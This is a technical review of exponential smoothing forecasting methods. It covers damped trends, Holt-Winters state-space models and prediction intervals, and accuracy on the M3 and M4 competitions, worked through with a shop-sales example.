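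A straight-line trend did worse than simple smoothing because it consistently overestimated demand. That result does not transfer directly to Holt-Winters. Gardner used Brown's version of the straight-line trend, which has a single constant for level and slope, so a jump in demand also raised the slope and later forecasts went too high. He thought Holt's version would probably do much better. The series were also quarterly, with no seasonal pattern and extremely erratic demand. In 78% of them, at least one quarter had no demand. The fitted φ was 0.6, which limits total projected growth to one and a half times the latest quarterly slope and makes the damped trend close to simple smoothing. Gardner attributed its advantage partly to trends in expensive items, but mainly to a faster response when demand jumped to a new level.

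### φ as the chance that growth continues

For 25 years the case for damping rested on its record in tests. McKenzie and Gardner (2010), in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, described series for which damped forecasts have the lowest possible mean squared error. In their model, the old slope continues each month with probability φ; otherwise a new slope begins from that month's random shock. A series then consists of stretches of steady growth that end without warning.

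The slope continues through the first month with probability φ, through the first two with probability φ², and so on, so the expected rise over h months is the slope times φ + φ² + … + φʰ, which is the damped forecast. With φ = 0.9, growth lasts 9 more months on average. The forecast rise of 64.6 is an average over many possible paths. Growth stops at once in 10% of them, and in 28% it lasts the whole year and the level rises by the full 120.

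McKenzie and Gardner wrote that this reversed their earlier view, in which the straight line was the basic model and damping was a precaution for long horizons. They now argued that trends which restart at random are closer to how real series behave, and that the straight line is a good approximation over short horizons. The same argument covers additive seasonal terms. They did not test it on data, and forecast accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, because a slope that fades smoothly by a factor of φ each month gives the same forecasts. The two explanations do predict different spreads of outcomes around the forecast. Giacomo Sbrana and Andrea Silvestrini later worked on estimating models of this kind and published results for competition data in 2022.

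### What the fitted constants look like

Fitting φ to each series amounts to choosing among several simpler methods. Gardner and McKenzie (2011), in *Why the damped trend works*, counted how often each one came up in the 3,003 series of the M3-competition, again on deseasonalised data. They estimated the starting slope either from the first five observations or from all the observations in the fitting period. This table combines their categories for the monthly series:

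| Result of the fit, monthly series | Start from first five | Start from all |
|---|---|---|
| Damped trend with a slope that updates | 47.5% | 32.6% |
| Starting slope that only fades (β = 0, φ below 1) | 45.6% | 45.0% |
| Undamped slope (φ = 1) | 5.2% | 21.3% |
| No slope | 1.7% | 1.1% |

With either starting rule, fitting produced a damped trend for more than three-quarters of the monthly series. It produced Holt's method with an updating slope, the counterpart of ordinary Holt-Winters, for 3.6% of them with one rule and 0.8% with the other.

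These percentages overstate how often the method forecasts a trend. When β is zero, the initial slope is multiplied by φ every month of the history. With φ = 0.9, only 0.2% of it is left after five years. The forecast is then flat, as in simple smoothing, although the table counts the series as having a damped trend. Gardner later reported that the forecast trend was negligible in about half of the series with damping.

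The count also doesn't prove that trends fade. The program chose φ from the one-step errors, which are almost the same whether φ is 0.98 or 1, and any value below 1 counted as damping. The share of monthly series left undamped quadrupled when the starting slope was calculated from all the data. Accuracy hardly changed, as the two rules for the starting slope gave average sMAPEs of 13.5% and 13.8% over all 3,003 series.

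### Trends that last

The main objection to damping is that some trends do continue. Gardner acknowledged in 2015 that the method may forecast too low on such series. The shortfall can be larger than the 55.4 in the break-even example, which assumed that the estimated slope was correct at the origin. Suppose a forecaster fixes φ at 0.9 for a shop that has grown by 10 a month for years. The slope estimate loses a tenth of its value each month, and only forecast errors can restore it. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.03, the estimates settle at the point where every next-month forecast is 17.5 too low. The table shows the results for the forecast twelve months ahead:

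| φ | Estimated slope | Next-month forecast too low by | Twelve-month error if growth continues | Twelve-month error if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 17.5 | 98 too low | 22 too high |
| 0.98 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 35 too low | 85 too high |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 120 too high |

For this shop, damping at 0.9 lowers the expected squared error only if the chance of an immediate stop exceeds 41%, not 23%.

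Gardner replies that the forecaster should estimate φ from the series instead of fixing it in advance. If sales vary at random with a standard deviation of 50, a constant error of 17.5 adds about 12% to the mean squared one-step error, so a fit to several years of data will usually move φ closer to 1. The fit will not distinguish 0.98 from 1, because the difference changes the squared error by only about 1%. A fitted damped trend can therefore still fall short of a lasting trend, but by much less than one with φ fixed at 0.9.

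Another remedy is to damp only part of the trend. *Orbit* (2020) describes a forecasting package that adds a damped local slope to a global trend, which continues throughout the forecast. If 5 of the shop's 10 units of monthly growth belong to the global trend and φ is 0.9, the twelve-month rise is 60 + 32.3 = 92.3 units. This reduces the shortfall if growth lasts, but if growth stops for good, the twelve-month forecast is 92.3 units too high. The package also offers a logistic global trend, which levels off, but to use it well a forecaster has to know roughly where growth will end.

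### Choosing a trend for each series

If some trends last and others don't, it seems sensible to damp only the second group. In 1988 Gardner and McKenzie published a rule for this, based on differencing, which replaces a series with its changes. Gardner's review sets it out. For a seasonal series, the forecaster compares the variance of three series:

- the change from the same month a year earlier
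- the monthly change in that yearly change
- the monthly change in the second series

The rule selects a seasonal method with no slope if the first has the smallest variance, a damped trend if the second does, and a straight-line trend if the third does.

The rule can fail on the series that most need a slope. Suppose the shop's sales grow by exactly 10 a month and also vary independently from month to month with a standard deviation of 50. The yearly change is then 120 plus noise, with a variance of 5,000. The second series has a variance of 10,000 and the third 30,000. The rule picks the method with no slope because steady growth only adds a constant to the yearly change, which doesn't affect its variance.

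Tests found similar problems. James Taylor applied the rule to the 1,428 monthly M3 series and found that it classified some clearly trending series as having no trend. Leonard Tashman and Joseph Kruk compared three selection procedures, including this one, on 103 short yearly series and 29 quarterly and monthly ones. The procedures often disagreed about the best method for a series, and the damped trend did better on series with strong trends than on those for which the procedures had selected it. This counts against the procedures, but it also answers the first objection, because the fitted damped trend coped well with strong trends in both studies.

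Automatic selection by a statistical criterion was less accurate than the damped trend at long horizons. Hyndman and colleagues fitted many exponential smoothing models to each series and chose one with Akaike's information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Gardner compared their results on the 1,001 series with those of the damped trend applied to every series. At twelve steps the error was 17.2% with automatic selection and 16.7% with the damped trend, and at eighteen steps it was 29.0% and 21.7% respectively. The 1988 rule, which aimed to save effort, chose a simpler method than the damped trend for about 40% of the M-competition series and was slightly more accurate on average.

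Gardner developed the damped trend, so his verdict on it is not independent. *Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of retail forecasting, also describes it as very robust and hard to outperform. Of the 65 empirical studies in Gardner's review, only seven considered a damped trend, and five of those were his own.

### Resetting the slope after a break

Damping hedges against a future change in growth. Once growth has changed, the forecaster can try to detect the break and restart the estimates. According to *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023), a smoothed slope usually works best when the trend changes gradually, so restarting should help most after an abrupt change.

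The Navy system already had a rule of this kind. If demand was more than three standard deviations from its normal value, the program left the forecast unchanged for that quarter. If the next quarter was also outside the limits on the same side, the program restarted the method from the last four quarters. Waiting for a second reading kept a single outlier from triggering a restart. Gardner found that the rule improved performance only slightly, but kept it.

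A rule like this suits a jump in the level, but it would miss the shop's flattening. Random variation has a standard deviation of 50 units a month, so limits of three standard deviations are 150 units either side of zero, while the flattening adds at most 24 units to any one-step error. The running total of the errors is a better signal. It reaches about −120 units six months after growth stops, but random variation alone gives a six-month total with a standard deviation of about 122. Even after a year, the total is only about 1.4 standard deviations from zero. If the monthly standard deviation were only 20 units, the six-month total would be about 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and a careful planner would probably notice.

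Restarting the method after a break adds error because the new slope has to be estimated from the few months since. If the seasonal terms are known and sales vary with a standard deviation of 50 a month, a regression line through six months gives a slope with a standard error of 12. Over a twelve-month horizon that becomes an error of 143, more than the 94 by which the ordinary method overshoots at that point with β = 0.03. With twelve months of data the standard error falls to 4.2, and the error in the twelve-month forecast to 50. It is safer to restart the level and set the slope to zero. But by the break-even formula, removing all the growth lowers the expected squared error only if there is more than a 50% chance that growth has stopped.

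Recent work approaches the detection problem in other ways. *Convexification of mixed-integer quadratic optimization via decision diagrams* (2026) includes a version of Holt's method that allows a limited number of jumps in the level and slope, and chooses their months by optimisation. A 60-month series has 2⁶⁰ possible combinations of break dates, too many to try one by one, so the algorithm merges partial solutions that leave nearly the same problem for the remaining months. *Solving Convex Quadratic Optimization with Indicators Over Structured Graphs* (2026) uses related mathematics to correct outliers in simple smoothing, and its approach can be extended to trend and seasonal versions. Both methods locate breaks or outliers in past data, but a jump in the last month or two is still hard to tell from an outlier.

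The effect of an undetected break on forecast accuracy depends on its kind. Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026), in *SynForecast*, added shifts in level, but not in slope, to monthly series while keeping the rest of each series the same. Automatically selected exponential smoothing lost little accuracy when the level had shifted six months or more before the forecast origin. A level error affects every horizon by the same amount, while a slope error grows with the horizon, so their result is little evidence that forecasts stay accurate after a trend flattens.

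### Faster constants

Another response is to raise the constants when errors become large and lower them when the series settles down. The Navy study tested such a scheme, devised by Trigg and Leach in the 1960s, which raises the constant for simple smoothing when recent errors mostly have the same sign. The results were almost the same as with a fixed constant.

In his review, Gardner found only one adaptive method with a credible gain in accuracy, which Taylor proposed in 2004. In this method, α depends on the size of the latest error through a curve that the forecaster fits to the data. In Taylor's test on 25,704 one-step forecasts for the monthly M3 series, it had the lowest MAPE of the methods compared. It is a version of simple smoothing, so it has no slope to correct. In a method with a slope, a higher α would delay the slope's correction, as in the flattening example.

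One scheme does apply to additive Holt-Winters. John Mentzer and Roger Gomes set α each month equal to the latest absolute percentage error, up to a maximum of 1. Their errors on the M-competition series were the lowest anyone had reported, but their method was the worst of the exponential smoothing methods in Taylor's test on the M3 series. Gardner could not explain the contradiction. The rule would work badly for the shop. The shop's one-step errors stay below 3% of sales after growth stops, apart from random variation, so α would be below 0.03 and the level would hardly respond to the change.

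### Judgement

A person may know that a factory is full or that a competitor has opened next door, but a smoothing rule cannot learn this from past sales. The evidence on judgement without such knowledge is mixed. *Rule-Based Forecasting vs. Damped-Trend Exponential Smoothing* (Gardner, 1999) compared the damped trend with two other approaches on yearly M-competition series. In the first, a user looked at each series and picked a method from a short list. Over a six-year horizon and 126 series, the median error was 8.4% for the user's choices and 7.8% for the damped trend. On a subset of 36 series, the user's choices had the lower mean error, 11.4% against 13.3%. The second approach combined forecasts using 99 rules drawn from expert practice. It had lower errors than the damped trend six years ahead on two of three groups of series.

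Gardner used his own judgement to remove early observations that seemed irrelevant from 16 of the 126 series, after looking at their graphs. This reduced the damped trend's mean error from 15.3% to 14.4%. Inspecting the graphs could not have prevented the worst errors. One series had fallen by 10% over the six years before the forecast origin, so the damped trend projected a further decline, but the series then grew by 250%.

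In 2015 Armstrong and two co-authors proposed rules for damping by judgement. One was to damp a recent trend towards the long-term trend when the two differ. Gardner objected that a lasting change also begins as a short-term departure from the long-term trend. When a product reaches the end of its growth phase, damping back towards the long-term trend makes the forecast too high. The shop would be such a case, with a long-term slope of 10 and a recent slope of zero. Gardner agreed that forecasters should damp unstable trends, but he preferred to set the amount of damping by fitting the model, because people find it hard to judge how unstable a series has to be to need damping.

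A planner who can't choose between trends can use several and compare the forecasts. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) does this for monthly counts from January 2020 to October 2026. It fits a straight line, a line whose level and slope change in January 2023, and a damped trend with additive seasonal terms. The last two are fitted to logarithms of the counts. The gap between the highest and lowest projections measures how much the forecast depends on the choice of trend. For the shop's next December, a straight line gives 1,130, a damped trend with φ = 0.9 gives 1,075 and no growth gives 1,010. That range has no probability attached, and growth that speeds up or turns into decline would fall outside it.

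## A statistical model and its prediction intervals, 1990 to 2008

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual value with a stated probability, such as 95 times in 100 for a 95% interval. To calculate one, a forecaster has to assume something about how the errors arise. Holt and Winters had given only rules for updating estimates. Between 1990 and 2008 statisticians worked out a formula for the spread of the errors, and then a full statistical model that leads to the same formula.

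### From a method to a model

Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes a forecasting method, a rule for computing a forecast, from a model, a mathematical description of how the data arise. Holt-Winters is a method, and companies often apply it to a whole group of series without looking for a model of each one, which makes it harder to say how large the errors should be.

Yar and Chatfield derived a formula for the additive version's prediction intervals in *Prediction intervals for the Holt-Winters forecasting procedure* (1990). They assumed only that the one-step errors are uncorrelated, without specifying a model, and found some large discrepancies between their intervals and those from other approaches. In his review, Gardner points out that the one-step errors are uncorrelated only if one particular ARIMA model describes the series, so the formula is the same as that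 model's.

In 1997 Keith Ord, Anne Koehler and Ralph Snyder published a general class of models for exponential smoothing. These are state-space models, which have one equation for the observed figure and others for the unseen quantities (the states) behind it. For additive Holt-Winters the equations are:

- sales: yₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₁₂ + εₜ
- level: Lₜ = Lₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αεₜ
- slope: bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + βεₜ
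- seasonal term: sₜ = sₜ₋₁₂ + γεₜ

The last three are the error-correction equations, with a random error ε in place of the one-step error e. The random errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

Older state-space models gave sales, the level and the slope separate random errors. In this model a single ε moves all of them, so a forecaster who knows the constants and starting values can work out every past ε from the sales figures. In the earlier one-month example, January's ε was −20, so the shop's true level is 1,004 and its true slope is 9.4. The current level, slope and seasonal effects are therefore known exactly, and only future errors can make the forecast wrong.

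In *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (2000), Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues matched a model to each method in a wider family, so a program could compute likelihoods, choose among the methods and produce prediction intervals for all of them. The same group, with Ord, collected the results in the book *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* (2008).

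Every method has two such models, one with additive errors and one with multiplicative errors (OTexts, *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*). With the same constants, they give the same forecasts but different intervals. Additive errors keep the same typical size as the series grows, while multiplicative errors grow in proportion to the forecast. The rest of this section uses additive errors.

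### The ARIMA model with the same forecasts

Ed McKenzie, Gardner's co-author on the damped trend, had already found in 1984 which ARIMA model corresponds to additive Holt-Winters. The first step is to take each month's change in sales and subtract the same month's change a year earlier:

wₜ = (yₜ − yₜ₋₁) − (yₜ₋₁₂ − yₜ₋₁₃)

This removes the level, any steady growth and any fixed seasonal pattern, so w is zero every month for the shop without random variation. Substituting the state-space equations leaves only errors:

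wₜ = εₜ − (1 − α − β)εₜ₋₁ + β(εₜ₋₂ + … + εₜ₋₁₁) − (1 − β − γ)εₜ₋₁₂ + (1 − α − γ)εₜ₋₁₃

The SAS documentation lists the additive Holt-Winters model, which for monthly data is ARIMA(0,1,13)(0,1,0)₁₂, meaning it has one monthly difference, one yearly difference and thirteen past errors. The constants α, β and γ determine all thirteen weights on those errors. With α = 0.3, β = 0.03 and γ = 0.1, the weights are −0.67 on last month's error, 0.03 on each of the ten before it, −0.87 on the error from a year ago and 0.60 on the one before that.

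Gardner thinks most seasonal models of this kind are too complex for an analyst to find with the Box-Jenkins procedure. But if β is zero, the ten small weights become zero and the model is very close to the one Box and Jenkins fitted to the logarithms of the airline series. The two differ only in the last weight, by αγ, which is 0.03 here.

### How the error grows with the horizon

Like the twelve-month error in the discussion of fitting, an h-month error is the last one-step error plus a share α + jβ of each earlier one, where j is the number of months from that error to the target. Under the model the one-step errors are independent, so their variances add. The variance of the h-month error is σ² times one plus the sum of (α + jβ)² for j from 1 to h − 1. Each square is α² + 2αβj + β²j². The numbers from 1 to h − 1 sum to h(h − 1)/2 and their squares to (h − 1)h(2h − 1)/6, which gives

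variance = σ² × {1 + (h − 1)[α² + αβh + β²h(2h − 1)/6]}

for horizons up to twelve months. *Prediction Distributions and Intervals*, a chapter of the 2008 book, gives this formula with an extra term for longer horizons, and describes it as equivalent to Yar and Chatfield's.

The seasonal constant γ drops out because an error changes only the seasonal term of its own calendar month. If the target is next December, the errors from January to November change the other eleven seasonal terms but not December's. At thirteen months the target is the January after next. Next January's error changes January's seasonal term, so the share for that error is α + 12β + γ.

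A 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If σ is 20 and β is 0.03, the shop's interval is 900 ± 39 for next January and 1,130 ± 75 for next December.

An older rule multiplied σ by √h. That is correct only for a random walk, in which every error passes in full into all later months (α = 1 and β = 0). Chatfield and Gardner both warn against it. This table compares it with the formula for α = 0.3, in multiples of σ:

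| Horizon | √h rule | β = 0 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 months | 1.73 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 2.45 | 1.20 | 1.33 | 2.01 |
| 12 months | 3.46 | 1.41 | 1.91 | 4.39 |

Twelve months ahead, the rule makes the interval about 80% too wide when β is 0.03 and about 20% too narrow when β is 0.15.

The last column shows how much a slope that adapts quickly widens the prediction intervals. In the flattening example, β = 0.15 cut the twelve-month overshoot by more than half within three months, but it also gives an interval for next December of ±172, from 958 to 1,302. According to the chapter, the variance grows linearly with the horizon when β is zero, and as the cube of the horizon when it isn't.

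These figures assume that the slope varies as much as β implies. If the true slope is fixed, a large β increases the error without any benefit. With β = 0.15, the root-mean-square error is then 12% larger than necessary one month ahead and 2.4 times as large as necessary twelve months ahead. With β = 0.03, it is 2.5% and 25% larger than necessary. The formula is wrong in this case too, because the one-step errors are correlated, and it makes the twelve-month interval about 50% too wide.

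### What the interval leaves out

Under the model, the slope changes each month by β times a random error. With σ = 20 and β = 0.03, the standard deviation of its change over a year is 0.03 × 20 × √12, or about 2. The shop's growth fell by 10 in one month. Even over a year, a fall that large would be nearly five standard deviations and should happen less than once in a million years of such data.

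| Month | Forecast | Lower limit of 95% interval | Sales if growth stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 900 | 861 | 890 |
| April | 1,050 | 1,004 | 1,010 |
| May | 1,060 | 1,011 | 1,010 |
| June | 1,070 | 1,018 | 1,010 |
| December | 1,130 | 1,055 | 1,010 |

Sales leave the interval in the fifth month and are 45 units below it by December. A forecast made six months after growth stopped is still 94 units too high twelve months ahead, more than the 75 that the interval allows. One made after nine months is 68 units too high, and the interval contains the flat path again.

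The interval would have contained the actual sales if the shop's sales had been noisier. With σ = 50, the interval for next December is ±187, and a fall of 10 in the slope is only about two standard deviations. The interval fails on the smooth series, where a planner has most reason to trust it.

A damped trend does better here. With φ = 0.9 and an estimated slope of 10, the forecast for next December is 1,075 and the standard error is 1.72σ, so the interval with σ = 20 runs from 1,007 to 1,142. It barely includes sales of 1,010 if growth stops, and it includes 1,130 if growth continues. It is narrower than the straight-line interval but covers both outcomes because its centre lies between them.

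The 2008 chapter lists three sources of uncertainty: the choice of model, the future errors, and the estimates of the constants and starting values. The formula accounts only for the future errors. The chapter cites earlier work by Hyndman and describes the choice of model as a much bigger source of error than the estimates.

Chatfield cites David Draper's examination of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. Their prediction intervals often differed greatly, and none contained the actual price. Draper estimated that only about 20% of the total uncertainty was uncertainty about the future given a chosen model, which is the part analysts normally count.

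Estimating the constants makes prediction intervals much less reliable on short series. Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, tested this by generating artificial monthly series from the additive Holt-Winters model, estimating the constants as a forecaster would, and counting how many later values fell inside the intervals. Although the model was correct by construction, the formula's 95% intervals contained only about 78% of the values, averaged over horizons from 1 to 24 months.

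Most of the shortfall came from the shorter series. Averaged over 90%, 95% and 99% intervals, coverage was 76% of what it should have been with 36 months of data and 90% with 72. Snyder and his colleagues took the starting values from the first three years, which was the whole sample for the shorter series, so the fitted errors were probably too small. Coverage was worst at α = 0.8, the highest value in the study.

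### Coverage on competition data

With real series, the model may also be wrong. In *Forecast Combination* (Free Range Stats, 2016), Peter Ellis tested the intervals on all 3,003 series of the M3 competition, using a program that chose an exponential smoothing model for each series. The 95% intervals contained 90% of the actual values, and the 80% intervals contained 75%. Automatically chosen ARIMA models did slightly worse, with 88% and 74%. When Ellis used the lower of the two methods' lower limits and the higher of their upper limits, coverage rose to 94% and 83%.

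Ellis also found that a few series had every actual value outside the interval. A break in the trend would have this effect, which cannot be seen from an average coverage of 90%. He reported better coverage for series with longer forecast periods. In the M3 collection, monthly series have the longest forecast periods and yearly series the shortest, so this comparison between whole series does not show that intervals become more reliable as the horizon grows.

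*Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* gives separate figures for the 1,428 monthly series. The 90% intervals from automatic exponential smoothing contained 87% of the values, and the 98% intervals contained 95%. On yearly series, the 90% intervals contained only 79%.

On the monthly series, about 8.6% of actual values were above the 90% interval and 4.3% were below it, when each figure should have been 5%. Forecasts that overshot would have left more values below the interval than above it. One possible reason that more values were above is that the program could choose a damped trend or no trend, and such forecasts fall short when growth continues.

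Intervals that are too narrow may still be better than the alternatives. The M4 competition of 2018 scored intervals on both their width and their misses. *Focused Bayesian Prediction* (2019) reports that exponential smoothing with normally distributed errors, entered by the organisers, had the fourth-best score.

All these results are for programs that choose among many exponential smoothing models, including additive Holt-Winters. None of the tests reports coverage for additive Holt-Winters separately. A forecaster who always uses a straight-line trend would probably see more values below the interval than there were with these programs.

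### Simulation

A program can also find an interval by simulation. It starts from the latest level, slope and seasonal terms, draws twelve random errors, and runs the model forward to get one possible year. The middle 95% of the December values from 5,000 such years form the interval. With normal errors and fixed constants, this reproduces the formula, apart from sampling error. Unlike the formula, the program can also draw the errors from the shop's past errors, or draw new constants for every run.

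Snyder and colleagues ran simulations that drew σ and the smoothing constants from a distribution around their estimates. The resulting 95% intervals contained about 90% of the values, compared with 78% for the formula. When Ellis switched to simulated intervals with resampled past errors on real data, coverage of the 95% intervals fell from 90% to 88%. If the model is wrong, the simulated values spread out around the wrong forecast.

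Simulation is also convenient for totals. A planner who buys a year's stock at once needs the uncertainty of the year's total sales. Adding up the monthly variances understates it, because one early error affects all the later months. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.03, the total has a standard error of 13σ, but adding the variances as if the months were independent gives 5σ. With σ = 20, the 95% interval for the total is ±510 units. If growth stops at the forecast origin, sales fall short of the forecast by 780 units, which is outside that interval.

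### Past errors at each horizon

The alternative is to measure the errors of past forecasts. The forecaster makes a forecast twelve months ahead from each month in the history and records the errors, then does the same for every other horizon. Chatfield notes that the simplest version uses errors from the fitting period, which tend to be smaller than real forecast errors. The measured spread can also be erratic at long horizons, and may even fall as the horizon grows, so he suggests averaging it over neighbouring horizons.

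W. H. Williams and M. L. Goodman avoided the first problem in 1971 by taking the errors from a rolling-origin test. On monthly counts of business telephone lines, the errors followed a skewed rather than a normal distribution, and intervals based on them gave promising results. Few forecasters took up the method, presumably because it needed too much computing.

In 1988 Gardner proposed prediction intervals that combine the fitted errors at each horizon with wide limits that do not assume a normal distribution. Their coverage on the M-competition data was very close to the targets. Chatfield objected that the intervals were sometimes too wide to be useful.

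Conformal prediction is a more recent version of the same idea. In its basic form, the forecaster ranks the absolute errors from held-back months and uses one of the largest as the half-width of the interval. The interval has the intended coverage if the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, but errors in a time series usually aren't exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes a version that keeps the months in order and ranks the errors separately for each horizon. The *conformalForecast* software (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) stores these errors by horizon and updates the intervals as new data arrive.

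Short series limit all such methods. In the earlier example, 60 months of data gave 25 twelve-month errors. A 95% conformal interval then has to use the largest of these errors, so one bad year determines its width.

They also react slowly when growth stops. The shop's first twelve-month error after the stop is only 10, because the forecast was made the previous January and growth continued for eleven of the twelve months it covered. The errors then rise by 10 a month and reach 120 only after a year.

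*Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It uses 14,407 monthly series from the M4 competition and horizons of one to twelve months. Its score compares the whole forecast distribution with the actual value, much as absolute error does for a single forecast. For automatically chosen exponential smoothing models, replacing the normal distribution with the distribution of past errors improved the score by 3.3%, and conformal prediction improved it by 3.1%.

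Errors from the fitting period worked better than true forecast errors, which gave gains of only 1.8%. They also took less time to compute, about half a second per series against 83 seconds. Their better performance goes against the usual advice, but each series had 27 years of data, so the constants were probably well estimated. A shop with five years of sales might get a different result.

Zaborowski and colleagues took the shape of the distribution from one-step errors and calculated how it widens with the horizon from the model's formula. They did not test separate errors for each horizon. Their gains therefore come from correcting the assumption of normal errors, and their method would not correct a wrong assumption about the slope.

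A break already in the data makes the intervals too wide. *Foundation or Formula* (2026) compares classical methods with TimesFM-3, a forecasting model that Google trained in advance on many series. In simulated series with a structural break, the 80% intervals of every classical method contained between 97% and almost 100% of the values, because the break had inflated the estimate of σ. The intervals from TimesFM-3 were about half as wide and contained 83% to 89% of the values.

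The shop's trend flattens too gradually to widen the interval much. With σ = 20 and 60 months of data, the last twelve of them flat, the estimate of σ rises only to about 22.

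## Accuracy at one to twelve months since 2000

Since 2000, the main evidence on whether other methods are more accurate than additive Holt-Winters has come from the monthly series of two forecasting competitions, M3 and M4. Most of the comparisons use either Holt's method on deseasonalised data or a program that chooses a method for each series, which may be additive Holt-Winters. Errors in this section are sMAPEs unless stated otherwise.

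### The M3 competition

*The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) reports forecasts of 3,003 series, 1,428 of them monthly. The International Institute of Forecasters classes 474 of the monthly series as "micro" data, 334 as industry, 312 as national economies, 145 as finance, 111 as population and 52 as other. The organisers held back the last 18 months of each monthly series and compared the methods' forecasts of those months, all made from a single origin.

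Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, reprinted the errors by horizon:

| Method | 1 step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 months | 15 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 8.4 | 11.3 | 14.0 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| Damped trend | 8.8 | 12.0 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 17.5 | 18.9 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 9.2 | 12.2 | 14.8 | 14.1 | 17.8 | 19.3 |
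| Simple smoothing | 9.5 | 12.7 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 19.4 |
| Holt | 9.0 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 14.8 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Naive 2 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 19.3 | 20.7 |

The columns for one, three and six steps average all 3,003 series, so six steps means six years for the yearly series. The last three columns cover only monthly series. All the methods used deseasonalised data, and Holt's method is the closest of them to additive Holt-Winters.

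One step ahead, Holt's method beats simple smoothing by 0.5 points and is only 0.2 behind the damped trend. By the third step it has lost its lead over simple smoothing. Twelve months ahead, it is 0.3 points worse than simple smoothing and 0.9 worse than the damped trend, which makes its error about 6% larger than the damped trend's. At fifteen and eighteen months it trails the damped trend by 1.3 points. The gap of 1.5 at six steps is probably larger than it would be for monthly data alone, because a straight-line forecast can miss by more over six years than over six months.

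Naive 2 repeats the last deseasonalised figure and then restores the seasonal pattern. A forecast twelve months ahead is for the same calendar month as the last observation, so the method restores the same seasonal factor it removed, and the forecast equals the last actual figure. The seasonal naive forecast is the same, so its twelve-month error is also 16.0%. The error is 1.2 percentage points lower for Holt's method and 2.1 points lower for the damped trend.

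These gaps look small next to the 1985 damping test, where the mean error at twelve steps fell by 3.2 percentage points. That test used MAPE, which has no upper limit, so a few very bad forecasts could add a lot to the average. The M3 figures use sMAPE, which in its usual form cannot exceed 200% for one forecast. They therefore understate the error of the worst straight-line forecasts, though they may better describe accuracy on ordinary series.

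Seasonality matters more than the choice of trend in these data. In *Models for optimising the theta method*, Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016) forecast the 1,428 monthly series using a damped trend, with and without seasonal adjustment. Averaged over all 18 months, the error was 13.96% with adjustment and 16.25% without. Simple smoothing on the adjusted data had an error of 14.17%, so adding a damped slope reduced the error by only 0.2 points. They found significant seasonality in only 780 of the series and used no seasonal terms for the other 648, whereas additive Holt-Winters would estimate twelve for each.

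A later simulation of stock control on M3's monthly industry series did include Holt-Winters. Holt-Winters and Holt's method both performed poorly, and combinations of methods gave the best results.

### The Theta method

The most accurate method in the M3 table, published by Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos in 2000, splits a series into lines with more or less curvature. Hyndman and Billah (2001) showed in *Unmasking the Theta method* that it gives the same forecasts as simple smoothing with a constant added each month.

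Let Y be the deseasonalised series and R the regression line through all of it. For any number θ, the method defines a new line

θ × Y + (1 − θ) × R

With θ = 0 this is R, the straight regression line. With θ = 2 it is 2Y − R, which has the same average and slope as the data but is twice as far from the regression line in every month. The average of the two is Y, the original data.

The method extends the regression line R at its slope of B per month. It forecasts the other line, 2Y − R, with simple smoothing, which gives a flat forecast. The average of the two forecasts rises by B/2 per month, half the slope of the regression.

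On the shop's data, the regression slope is 10, so Theta adds 5 a month. Another successful M3 entry averaged the forecasts of simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend. The table shows how much growth each approach adds to the shop's level if all of them start from the correct level:

| Months ahead | Straight line | Theta | Damped, φ = 0.9 | Average of simple, Holt and damped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
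| 1 | 10 | 5 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 42.2 | 34.1 |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 64.6 | 61.5 |
| 18 | 180 | 90 | 76.5 | 85.5 |

At twelve months the last three forecasts are within five units of each other, and all project roughly half of the fitted growth, though by different methods. The Theta forecast rises without limit and is above the damped one from the fourteenth month.

In practice Theta doesn't start from the correct level, because simple smoothing lags behind a growing series. For a long series, the forecast h months ahead is

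smoothed level + (B/2) × (h − 1 + 1/α)

The 1/α term offsets half of the lag. With α = 0.3, the shop's smoothed level is 977, and Theta's level forecast for twelve months ahead is 1,048. If growth stops at the forecast origin, this forecast is 48 too high, compared with 120 for Holt's method. If growth continues, it is 72 too low. Theta therefore has a lower expected squared error than Holt's method if the chance that growth stops immediately is more than 30%.

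Theta adapts very slowly, however. Its slope comes from a regression through the whole history, and a few flat months hardly change that. Six months after the shop's growth stops, the regression slope has fallen only from 10 to 9.4, and after a year it is 8.3. The table compares the overshoot of a twelve-month forecast with that of Holt's method from the earlier flattening example (α = 0.3 for both, β = 0.03 for Holt):

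| Months since growth stopped | Holt | Theta |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 48 |
| 6 | 94 | 64 |
| 9 | 68 | 62 |
| 12 | 46 | 59 |

When sales flatten, Holt's overshoot shrinks as its slope adjusts. Theta's overshoot grows at first, because its smoothed level catches up with sales while its projected growth barely changes, and after a year it is larger than Holt's. Halving the slope, as Theta does, helps protect against a future change in trend but does little once sales have already flattened.

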